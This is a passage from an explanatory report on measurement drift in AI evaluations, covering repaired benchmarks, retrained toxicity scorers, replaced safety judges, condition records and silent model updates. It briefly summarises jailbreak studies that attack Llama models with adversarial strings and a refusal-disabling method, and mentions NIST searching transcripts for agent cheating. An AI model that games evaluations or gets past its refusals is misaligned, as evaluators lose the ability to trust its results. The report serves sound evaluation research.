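An earlier repair by Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, gives a better idea of how much the environment alone can affect a score. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai adjusted all 89 environments to run under Claude Code. One adjustment was installing a small system utility whose absence had crashed the agent. According to Z.ai, these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

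Buchanan and colleagues rerun each task's reference solution to find outside changes. If a known-correct solution no longer passes, something around it has changed. This works better than asking the cheaper AI auditors, which often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. But it can't detect a change that makes a task easier, because the reference solution will still pass.

Developers who run the benchmark have also made repairs themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one team stored its own copies of the outside packages for seven Terminal-Bench tasks. Some packages had gone out of date. The team also ran so many tasks at once that it hit the package hosts' download limits, which made some tasks fail, so the number of tasks running at once had become one of the evaluation conditions.

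### Rankings can survive when scores do not

The repairs to Terminal-Bench barely changed the order of the agents, so someone choosing the best coding agent could have used either version. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.958, and no agent moved by more than three places.

Safety limits usually depend on absolute scores. Suppose a company lets an agent work unsupervised as long as it solves fewer than 50% of the hacking tasks in a benchmark. The agent solves 44%, and the company approves it. Then the benchmark's maintainers fix some tests that had rejected working attacks, and the same agent solves 56%. Its rank among competitors may not change, but its score is now too high for approval.

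*On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* makes the general point that rankings are robust to distortions that affect every model alike, but judging one model's abilities requires a valid absolute score.

Many changes affect some models more than others. After repairs to 28 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost points. Nineteen of the repaired tasks were hard, so repairing them did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed much more time, the repairs also moved GLM 5.1 ahead of GPT-5.4. The correlation is high partly because many of the 19 agents were far apart to begin with. In HealthCraft, the faults lowered GPT-5.4's score far more than Claude's. If GPT-5.4 had been slightly stronger, it would have overtaken Claude once Dent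 had fixed them.

### Websites that change during a benchmark's life

OSWorld, released in 2024, tests whether agents can operate an ordinary desktop computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how some of those sites changed over 15 months. Speedtest.net removed the option to download results as a spreadsheet file, which one task required. Budget.com, a car rental site, began asking visitors to prove they were human. Other sites changed their page layout, so the scoring program, which looked for particular elements on the page, could no longer recognise a correct result.

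About ten people spent two months working through more than 300 reported problems, which also included ambiguous instructions and overly strict scoring. Where possible, they changed the scoring rules rather than the tasks. They replaced some heavily protected sites with similar ones, extended booking dates that were about to expire and labelled tasks that were likely to break again. XLANG Lab asks users of the new version to compare their results only with other results from that version.

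The benchmark was still unstable after the repairs. In a later review, Epoch AI found that about 10% of the tasks still relied on live data from the internet. In one, the model must find the cheapest hotel in New York next weekend, and the grader checks the answer against the exact structure of a TripAdvisor page. XLANG Lab had also changed about another 10% of the instructions since the big update, which makes it hard to tell how much of any rise in scores comes from better models.

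Benchmark developers have since dealt with this in different ways. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on a computer-use agent, still uses live websites and refreshes the time-sensitive tasks before each evaluation. This keeps the tasks valid but makes each test slightly different from the last. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues against using live sites for repeatable tests, because the correct answers can change and sites are likely to block automated visitors more aggressively.

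XLANG Lab took the opposite approach in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) and built 31 websites of its own, including email, banking and team chat. The researchers can still send the agent a new message mid-task, but they decide what it contains. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) compromises by updating its mix of tasks to follow what people currently use agents for, but publishing them in dated releases that stay fixed.

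Fixed copies of websites are better than live sites for measuring whether an agent has changed. They can't show how the agent will behave on a real website after a redesign, such as whether it will notice that a button now confirms a payment without a second step. A company that relies on fixed copies has to check the live site separately.

Terminal-Bench now expects its tasks to keep changing. In version 4.0, the maintainers removed 8 tasks, fixed 19, set new resource limits using Segato's method and gave every task eight hours. Terminal-Bench also uses its three-part version numbers to tell people what to do with old results:

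- If the first number changes, the agent's task or environment has changed, and evaluators must run the test again.
- If the second number changes, only the scoring has changed, and they can score the stored attempts again.
- If the third number changes, the old results still stand.

The maintainers raised the benchmark's major version number to 4 because both the resource limits and the set of tasks had changed. Harbor, which hosts the benchmark, recommends that developers cite the exact version with any score they publish. But version numbers track only the maintainers' own changes. If a package that a task downloads changes tomorrow, the benchmark will still be labeled 4.0.0 until somebody notices the change.

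## Judging a change in the scorer

Terminal-Bench advises scoring stored attempts again when only its scoring rules have changed. This saves work, but it can change the scores of old outputs. If a developer retrains a scorer, replies that a model wrote years ago may be rated more or less harmful than before, and readers who compare the new scores with published ones will think the model has changed.

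The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. Newspapers used it to moderate comments, and researchers adopted it to measure toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to score the output of language models, and 29 used it to filter language models' training data.

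### The same text with a new score

Many of these evaluations relied on RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each cut in two. The evaluator prompts a model with the first part of a sentence and sends the model's continuation to Perspective API. A continuation that scores above 0.5 counts as toxic.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the original prompts with the service in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 in the published scores to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper says 49%, which doesn't match its own counts). About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

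The change also affected HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that keeps adding new models to its rankings. HELM scored each model's continuations when the model joined and did not rescore them later, so its toxicity ranking, which puts the least toxic model first, mixed results from different versions of Perspective API. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places even though its share stayed at 10.1%.

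Most of these models had similar scores, so the new order may not matter much in itself. But the ranking went out of date after HELM had been running for only about six months.

The largest shift was in research on making models less toxic. One method, UDDIA, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% (the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts). A few months later, the same continuations scored 23.6%. Yet UDDIA looked worse relative to its competitors once Pozzobon and colleagues had rescored them all. The published comparison had taken the competitors' scores from a 2021 paper, so part of UDDIA's lead probably came from a more lenient scorer.

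### Old labels with new scores

Researchers made a further error by rescoring only part of the data. Perspective API scores also determine which prompts in RealToxicityPrompts count as toxic, and evaluators report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Most evaluators kept the 2020 prompt labels but scored new continuations with the current version of the API. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic, especially on toxic prompts, than scoring both with the same version did.

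Suppose, for example, that an evaluator has 400 prompts and the old version labels 100 of them toxic. The new version labels 54 of those toxic and the other 46 non-toxic. It also scores all the model's continuations, and labels some toxic after 27 of the 54 prompts, 5 of the 46 and 6 of the remaining 300.

| Version that labelled the prompts | Toxic continuations after toxic prompts | Toxic continuations after non-toxic prompts |
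|---|---|---|
| Old | 32 of 100 (32%) | 6 of 300 (2.0%) |
| New | 27 of 54 (50%) | 11 of 346 (3.2%) |

With the old labels, the model looks safer in both groups, although the continuations and their scores are identical. The old labels put the 46 disputed prompts in the toxic group, where they lower the rate because they are milder than the other prompts. The non-toxic group's rate also falls, because the disputed prompts are harsher than the ones that remain there. An evaluator who updates a scorer therefore has to redo everything produced with the old version, including the labels that sort the test items into groups.

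### Why a scorer should sometimes change

Many of the new scores were clearly better. In the published 2020 data, "Are you developing an IoT product" had a toxicity score of 0.78, and the beginning of a sentence about arthropods had a score of 0.84. By 2023, these scores had fallen to 0.02 and 0.11, while the score for an obscene line about breaking a table over someone had risen from 0.11 to 0.89. A researcher who kept the 2020 scores for comparability would still be counting the text about arthropods as toxic.

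Hartmann and colleagues harshly criticize how Jigsaw ran the service, but they accept that it needed retraining because people invent new slurs and coded language. The service also had known biases. Jigsaw itself reported that an early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Other researchers found that the service flagged African-American English too often, and that it scored a Hindi insult 0.10 and the English equivalent 0.97. Freezing a scorer with such biases means that its safety results will stay wrong for the people it misjudges.

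Leaving a scorer unchanged keeps a series of results comparable, but its faults remain and it becomes outdated as language changes. If the evaluator corrects it, new results are better but no longer match the old ones. An evaluator who has stored the old outputs can avoid much of this problem by rescoring the whole series, but better engineering can't remove it entirely. A company that promised to keep its toxicity rate below 5% on the old scale still has to decide what the limit should be on the new one.

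Users of Perspective API couldn't make this choice, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving them a version to pin or a list of changes. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the fall in UDDIA's score.

OpenAI is more open about changing its scorers. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers should generally not compare the new safety scores with those in earlier reports. Instead, it lists the previous ChatGPT model's scores next to the new one's. This is a reasonable compromise for deciding whether the new model is worse than the one it replaces, but outsiders can't follow safety over several years because each report supports only the comparisons in its own tables. The figures for earlier models also come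 from their latest versions, so a figure that differs from the one at launch may reflect a change in the model, the grader or both.

### What closing Perspective API makes impossible

Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. Jigsaw won't offer direct help with moving to another service.

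After that date, nobody will be able to score a new model's output on the Perspective scale or check a published score by repeating the request. Nobody will be able to rescore old and new outputs together either, as Pozzobon and colleagues did for HELM. Rankings based on Perspective therefore can't fairly include a model released in 2027.

To preserve some of this, Hartmann and colleagues collected scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published them. The developer of a replacement can score the same texts and see where the new scores differ from the old ones. Researchers can also check what labels an older dataset would have had under the service's final standards.

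The stored scores can't be used to determine how Perspective API would have rated a text outside the collection, or to recover the 2020 or 2023 versions that produced earlier published results. The service doesn't provide a version number, so the best available record is the time of each request. If Jigsaw retrained the model that summer, the collection mixes scores from two versions without labels to distinguish them. The release also omits the texts, so users must get them from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the collection only for historical comparison.

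A replacement scorer can easily bring back the original problem. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but OpenAI can change which model the name "omni-moderation-latest" refers to. Evaluators can keep their own copy of an open-weight guard model such as Llama Guard, but these models take their definition of harm from written instructions, so editing the instructions changes the scorer even if the weights stay the same.

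### Replacing the judge in a safety test

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two candidate judge models for its safety tests. On the same 190 turns of conversation, GPT-4o labelled 12.1% as full compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. The two judges gave the same label to 83.7% of the turns. A laboratory that switched from the first judge to the second would have reported that harmful compliance had fallen by more than half.

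In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison of eight scorers: a keyword rule, three classifiers and a GPT-4o judge with four different sets of instructions. They attacked two older Llama models by adding computer-generated strings of characters to 520 harmful requests, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies. The share of attacks counted as successful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the scorer, and two scorers differed on which model was safer.

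| Scorer | Successful attacks, Llama 2 | Successful attacks, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful replies, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench gap could be due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons, but the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant even though it was largely an error.

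Overall agreement is misleading here. All eight scorers gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies (89%), but nearly all of those were harmless. The scorers disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator considered harmful. Cohen's kappa between each scorer and the annotator, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation to 0.81 for a GPT-4o judge with written criteria. These figures depend on one person's labels, and another annotator might have labeled some replies differently.

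Even with the same judge, the success rate depends on the cutoff. One of the judges rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 once wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded their victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while another classifier and one of the judges treated it as parody. In 76 papers on attacks against language models, Wan and colleagues found only 5 that developed their own definition of harm and 23 that gave none. If the scorer supplies the only definition, replacing the scorer changes what "harmful" means in the result.

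Large differences usually survive a change of judge. All eight scorers rated a second attack, which disables refusals inside the model, as more successful than the first, by margins of 58 to 91 percentage points. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a keyword rule and a judge model gave different harm rates for 79 models but ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of office work, reports that the top and bottom of its ranking mostly hold under different judges, while the middle is less stable. A new judge, like the repairs to Terminal-Bench, is therefore a greater risk to fixed safety limits than to rankings.

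A judge can also become less accurate without changing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs. The judges had agreed well with people in earlier validation, but their accuracy often fell close to chance on outputs from other models, attacks or topics. The annotators saw only outputs that another judge had flagged as harmful. This excludes most obvious refusals, so the judges would do better on a complete test. Still, an evaluator who validated a judge on last year's model shouldn't assume that it works as well on this year's.

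### A newer version of the same judge

Evaluators often assume that a newer judge will be stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested this by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The last column of the table shows how much of the top 30% of proposals changed after the update.

| Update | Main change in the scores | Top 30% replaced |
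|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | The same score for 93% of proposals | 59% |

Some of this turnover is noise, because the selection also changes when the same version scores the proposals twice. The updates added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points of turnover beyond that noise for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral.

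An evaluator can correct the average after a general shift like Qwen's by converting the scores. Conversion doesn't work for Gemma because proposals with the same old score can get different new ones, so the evaluator has to rescore every item. Mistral's new version is useless for this task, and converting its scores won't help.

The Mistral fault would be easy to miss because the new version still wrote a specific comment on each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from bad ones. Only the final score had stopped varying. The same version could still tell good work from bad in code reviews, so a successful trial on one task doesn't show that a judge will work on another.

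Commercial judges are no more predictable. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 on the proposals, by 0.45 standard deviations in a small test and 0.73 in a larger one, but the newer GPT model found less harm in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. Zhang and Yang report that an earlier audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of a commercial judge. Because these figures come from research proposals rather than safety tests, they can't be used to predict how much a harm rate will move, but they are good evidence against assuming that it will move in a particular direction.

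### When the provider withdraws a judge

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used 12 models, all hosted on Amazon Bedrock, to grade student essays in Portuguese and then in English. Between the two rounds, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model, and the model then refused all 12 essays used to check that the judges hadn't changed. The study's rules, set in advance, didn't allow a substitute, so there are no English results for that judge. Requesting a specific version can prevent a silent replacement, but it doesn't oblige the provider to keep that version running.

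Replacing the judge with its successor would have been a substantial change. In all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between model versions, the newer one was systematically stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The usual check, correlation with human grades, would have revealed little of this. Every judge's correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56, even though the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average.

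While the old judge is still available, an evaluator can have both versions score the same outputs. Once it is gone, the new judge can rescore the old outputs for comparison with the stored scores, if both were kept. Otherwise the evaluator needs new items with human labels to connect the two scales. Sunkavalli tested this method with human-graded essays. It reduced a false decline of 133 points to almost zero, but the judges still disagreed about individual essays. In a safety test, the same correction might restore the average harm rate but leave the evaluator unsure which replies were harmful.

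## Recording and fixing the evaluation conditions

When a provider withdraws a judge model, an evaluator can rescore the old replies only if somebody kept them. To interpret the new scores, the evaluator also needs to know what produced the old ones. The same goes for every other evaluation condition, because nobody can tell whether a template or a memory limit has changed without knowing what it was before. A conditions record supplies that information. The evaluator makes it in five steps:

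1. List the components. The easiest way is to follow one test item from file to score and write down everything that handles it.
2. Name who controls each component, since that person or company is the one most likely to change it.
3. Record an identifier that would be different if the component were different.
4. Pin every component that allows it.
5. Mark the others as able to change, and record the date and time of the run.

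In the first step, evaluators easily overlook components that sit between two others. Many send requests through a company that passes them on to a host, and even the format of the request can matter. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the common one modelled on OpenAI's. A second language model plays the customer in tau-bench, so the list has to include that model too.

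For the third step, a version name is a weak identifier if its owner can reuse it. A hash, which is a short string computed from a file's contents, is stronger because changing a single character of the file changes the hash. Two evaluators can compare hashes to check that they used the same chat template. Similarly, a commit identifies one saved state of a program's code, and a digest identifies one exact container image. Some outside services offer no identifier, so the time of the run is the only way to match a result with a change that the provider announces later.

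### A record for one agent test

The record below is for the disk-space test described earlier, in which an agent must free space without deleting another team's backups. The evaluator runs an open-weight model on its own server and uses a judge hosted by a provider. All the values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Component | What the evaluator records | Who controls it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
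| Test items | Version 1.2.0, hash 9c41 | Evaluator | Pinned |
| Model | Weights hash 7be0, 16-bit | Evaluator, from a stored copy | Pinned |
| Chat template | Hash 51fa, date set to 1 October 2026 | Evaluator | Pinned |
| Tokenizer | Hash c3d8 | Evaluator | Pinned |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 8,000 tokens per reply, 5 runs per item | Evaluator | Pinned |
| Serving software | Version 2.4.1, two graphics processors, batches of up to 16 | Evaluator | Pinned, but the mix of requests in a batch varies |
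| Scaffold | Commit a81e, including the system prompt | Product team | Pinned |
| File tools | Schema hash 20bb, code version 3.1 | Product team | Pinned |
| Web search tool | Schema hash 8d17, no version number | Search company | Can change |
| Container | Image digest e07d | Evaluator | Pinned |
| Resource limits | 4 GB of memory guaranteed, killed above 8 GB, 30 minutes | Evaluator | Pinned |
| Harness | Version 1.8.0, commit 3f92 | Evaluator | Pinned |
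| Judge | Snapshot of 14 August 2026, instructions hash 66c9 | Judge's provider | Name pinned, serving software can change |
| Date | 14 October 2026, 09:10 to 11:45 UTC | – | – |

Several rows need more than a version number. The template row includes a date because a template that inserts the current date can give the model different input in October and November while its hash stays the same. Saving the final token IDs for a few items guards against this. The resource limits row has two memory figures because the memory use at which the system kills a container affects which solutions can work, as Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment showed.

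A tool's schema is the description of its name and parameters that the model receives. The schema hash stays the same if a programmer changes what the tool does without changing that description, so the record also needs the version of the tool's code. Similarly, the container digest identifies the image at the start of the task but not the packages the agent downloads afterwards, so some teams keep their own copies of those packages.

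If the product used a hosted model, the evaluator could no longer fill in the rows for the weights, template, tokenizer and serving software. One row would replace them, with the provider's name for the model and the words "can change". An evaluator who sees how many rows are gone will be more careful about what they conclude from the result.

Even that name should come from the endpoint's reply, not from the request. A record copied from the evaluator's settings would have missed the switch between Gemini models in Gringras's experiment. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models understand air traffic control messages, follows this practice. It reports the model names that appeared in the outputs and lists the snapshot names and run dates in an appendix.

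### Why the record has to come from the machine

Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, checked whether mammography machines of the same model produce the same kind of image across the UK. They asked 35 medical physics departments, which test the machines, for data from images of a standard test object. Twenty-eight responded, with data on 498 machines from January 2023 to February 2024. The researchers read the settings from each image file's header, a block of labelled fields that the machine fills in.

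| Machine | Number | Workstation software versions | Image processing versions or settings | Header field for processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0008,2111 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 | 0018,1400 and 0018,7006 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 | 0018,1400 and 0018,7006 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 | 0019,1062 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 | 0019,1062 |
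| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 | 0019,1010 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 | 0019,1010 |

The seven Fujifilm machines ran seven different software versions, and the five screening units they belonged to each had their own processing settings. One unit with Siemens machines used processing named after the unit, which no other Siemens machine in the audit used. Only a third of the Siemens machines used the standard X-ray dose, and some used 50% more, which changes the amount of noise in the image.

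The software version alone would not have revealed all this. Two Siemens machines with the same version, VB41A, processed images differently. Images from Hologic machines running version 1.10.0.412 contained three different combinations of settings. Some of that version's new features, such as an altered treatment of the breast's edge, were optional, so a hospital that records only "1.10.0.412" cannot tell whether they are on.

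Memory is a poor substitute for a written record of software versions, even for specialists. Mackenzie and colleagues attribute the jump in recalls in Aberdeen to version 1.10.0.412, but the image headers in that study place it at the upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. Someone who relied on the audit would look for the cause in the wrong release notes, and release notes are not always complete.

The header is hard to read, partly because each manufacturer stores the processing data in a different field. The researchers began with 93 candidate fields and narrowed them to the useful ones. Hologic's field holds up to 145 separate values, and manufacturers often supply no key to the letters and numbers. Some headers had gaps, and in the researchers' experience even a complete header can contain errors.

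A hospital can partly make up for this by keeping an image of the same test object alongside each record. The researchers compared two such images from one Fujifilm machine, taken five months apart, before and after a software update, and the second had visibly higher contrast. Because a test object differs from a breast and the researchers did not run any AI on the images, the audit can't show how many of these differences would change an AI's recommendations. But it does show that naming the manufacturer, such as Siemens or Hologic, does not adequately describe the input source.

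### What harnesses save by themselves

For language models, the harness can fill in much of the record. Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log for every run, according to its documentation. The log contains the task's name and version, the model's name, the sampling settings, any time or token limits, the commit of the evaluator's code and the version of Inspect. It also contains the conversation, tool calls and scores for each item.

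The LM Evaluation Harness, which the research group EleutherAI maintains, prints a version number beside each task's score. Its results file also includes the harness's commit, the versions of important software libraries, the random seeds, and the chat template with its hash. The harness saves the model's individual replies only if the user turns that option on, and without them an evaluator can't rescore the run later with a better judge.

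Task version numbers are reliable only if people update them whenever the task changes. If someone corrects a scoring fault like the one in BBQ but forgets to raise the task's version, results from before and after the fix will have the same version number even though they were scored by different rules. The commit helps distinguish them, provided that the evaluator ran the code without uncommitted edits.

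A harness also can't record details hidden behind the components it connects to. It can log a hosted model's name but not the precision of its weights. It can log which file defines the container, but if that file specifies the latest release of a base image, it may fetch a different image next month. The log may omit limits that a cloud company imposes on the whole machine. The evaluator has to add these details by hand or with a script that queries the machine at the start of each run.

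Logs from different harnesses are also hard to compare. The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* is meant to solve this with one format for results from any source. One row records Grok 2's result on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. It lists Arcadia Impact as the third-party evaluator and Inspect 0.3.87 as the harness, so a reader who doubts the score can look up what that release did.

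### What current guidance asks for

On 30 January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance on automated tests of language models. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyse and report results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that the draft treats the scaffold as a test setting and covers an agent's budget and the conditions under which a run stops.

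The NIST AI 800-2 draft is voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft focuses on what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to tests of how models behave.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed advice on records, building on the NIST draft. The Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the commit of their code and all settings, including the prompt templates and scoring rules. It also asks them to state whether the model's safeguards were on, to keep complete logs of the tested model and, separately, of any judge, and to label each run as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. Without those labels, someone reading the files later could mistake an incomplete trial run for the published result.

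These requirements are sensible, but the International Network's scope excludes tests of agents, of safeguards such as refusals, and of how a model tends to behave. Most safety evaluations fall into one of those groups. The Network says that many of its practices still apply to agents, and it refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft, for advice on scaffolds and containers. In November 2026 NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, and "SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI.

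Complete logs are worth keeping because it is hard to predict what questions will come up later. NIST, for example, built a tool to search the transcripts of its past agent evaluations for cheating, which it could not have done if it had kept only the scores. The drawbacks are that complete logs take up space and sometimes contain dangerous material that the evaluator has to protect.

The International Network does not say what an evaluator with little money should do first. A reasonable rule is to save first whatever can't be reconstructed later. The code and the container image will probably still be in an archive next year, but a hosted model's replies, the model name returned with them and the time of the request will be lost unless the evaluator saves them during the run.

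### Reporting a deviation

A record of the planned conditions is misleading if the test ran under different ones. AISI disclosed such a difference on 1 December 2026, when it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest test of hacking ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, but a setup error had given them extra access at the start. AISI also said it had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the versions that the public uses.

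The disclosure prevents mistaken comparisons with later results. Suppose AISI corrects the error and a newer model succeeds in only 8 of 12 runs. Readers who didn't know about the earlier model's extra access would conclude that the newer model was worse at hacking, when it might have done worse only because it started with less access.

A result for "every completed run" leaves out runs that didn't finish. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 100% if that run is excluded and 92% if it counts as a failure. Excluding it is fair if the problem had nothing to do with the model, but readers can judge that only if they know about the missing run.

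The evaluation protocol *PREP-Eval v1.0* requires evaluators to register their plan before the test and, in the last step, to document and explain every departure from it. A useful entry gives the planned condition, the actual condition, the runs affected, and whether the difference probably raised or lowered the score.

### Where pinning stops working

Hosted models are the hardest component to pin. A provider may offer both dated snapshots and a general name that always points to its newest version. Requesting a snapshot is better, but it fixes at most the weights. The provider can still change the serving software, default settings or safety filters, and only repeated tests of the endpoint can reveal these changes.

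Providers also retire snapshots, including one of the judges in Sunkavalli's essay study. An evaluator can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but also needs to keep software and hardware that can run it. For a hosted model, the most durable evidence is a complete set of stored inputs and outputs.

Freezing a container also conflicts with keeping it secure. Over time, attackers can read about more and more flaws that newer versions of its software have fixed. An evaluator can run the container on an isolated machine, but in a hacking test the old flaws may still make the agent's job easier. The product itself needs security updates, so it can't stay frozen for long. In July 2026, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that the head of FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US federal agencies, had told vendors that are slow to install security updates to stay out of government.

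The Aberdeen service could pause all changes to its X-ray machines during a study with an end date, but a service that uses an AI for ten years will have to accept updates. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that hospitals sometimes can't reverse a software update that harms the AI's performance. A hospital therefore needs its record, and ideally a trial on one machine, before the update reaches its other machines.

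### A frozen test, a test that follows the product, or both

A test with pinned conditions can stop representing the product as the product changes. Suppose a bank tests its customer-service assistant every quarter with the scaffold and tools from March. The scores stay comparable, but by September they may no longer apply to the assistant that customers use.

The alternative is to update the test whenever the product changes. The scores then apply to the current product, but a change in the score could come from the model, the scaffold or a tool. The table uses invented figures to show how many times the bank's assistant took an unsafe action in 200 runs of each test. The bank installed a new model in June, which it used in both tests, and a new scaffold in September.

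| Test | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scaffold and tools | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Scaffold and tools follow the product | 12 | 6 | 18 |

If the bank had run only the frozen test, it would have believed in September that its assistant was as safe as in June. The other test alone would have shown the rise, but the bank might have blamed the model's provider. Together, the two tests suggest that the new scaffold or its tools caused the rise. If both figures had risen, the bank would have looked first at the components the tests share, such as the model's endpoint and the judge.

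As in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, the right choice depends on what the claim is about. A laboratory needs the frozen test to find out whether its new model refuses dangerous requests more often than the last one did. A company that tells customers its assistant is safe needs the test that is updated as the product changes, and if it can run only one, it should choose that one. Running both is worthwhile when an undetected failure could do serious harm and several teams can change the product.

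Both tests should use the same scorer. The International Network says that evaluations in general may use different prompts and settings if the purpose requires it, but evaluators should always judge the outputs by the same criteria and with the same graders. When the scorer has to change, the bank should change it in both tests on the same day and rescore the stored runs from March and June.

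## Detecting changes that nobody announced

A conditions record can mark a hosted model or judge as able to change, but the evaluator still has to find out when it does. Methods for detecting a change need different kinds of access. Anyone who receives a reply can read its version field. Rescoring a control set (a fixed set of inputs or stored outputs) requires access to the scorer or the system. Monitoring output rates requires a steady supply of outputs. Statistical tests require many repeated requests to the endpoint, and some also need the model's probabilities.

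### Reading version fields

In Aberdeen, the image headers were enough to trace the jump in recalls to a software update. Hosted language models rarely come with such a useful record. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers disclose about their endpoints. All nine use version names or dates, and five document snapshots that customers can pin. But only two publish a list of which snapshot each general name points to, and none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind a name is the one described in its safety report. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" kept its name through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

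A more detailed field can change too often to be useful. OpenAI's system_fingerprint, for example, is a code meant to identify the configuration behind each reply. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names from March to May 2026 and collected 69,600 of these codes. Each name, including the dated snapshots, returned between 37 and 223 different codes. An evaluator who treated every new code as a change would have been alerted constantly. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

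Better identifiers are practical. Replicate, a hosting company, names each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies they examined.

### Rescoring stored outputs and watching rates

Maintainers of a benchmark that relies on a hosted scorer can store a set of texts and rescore them every time they add a model. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this because of the drift they found in Perspective API. If the scores change, the tested model can't be the cause, because the texts are fixed. The maintainers should then rescore all earlier models, and mark or remove the results of any they can't rescore.

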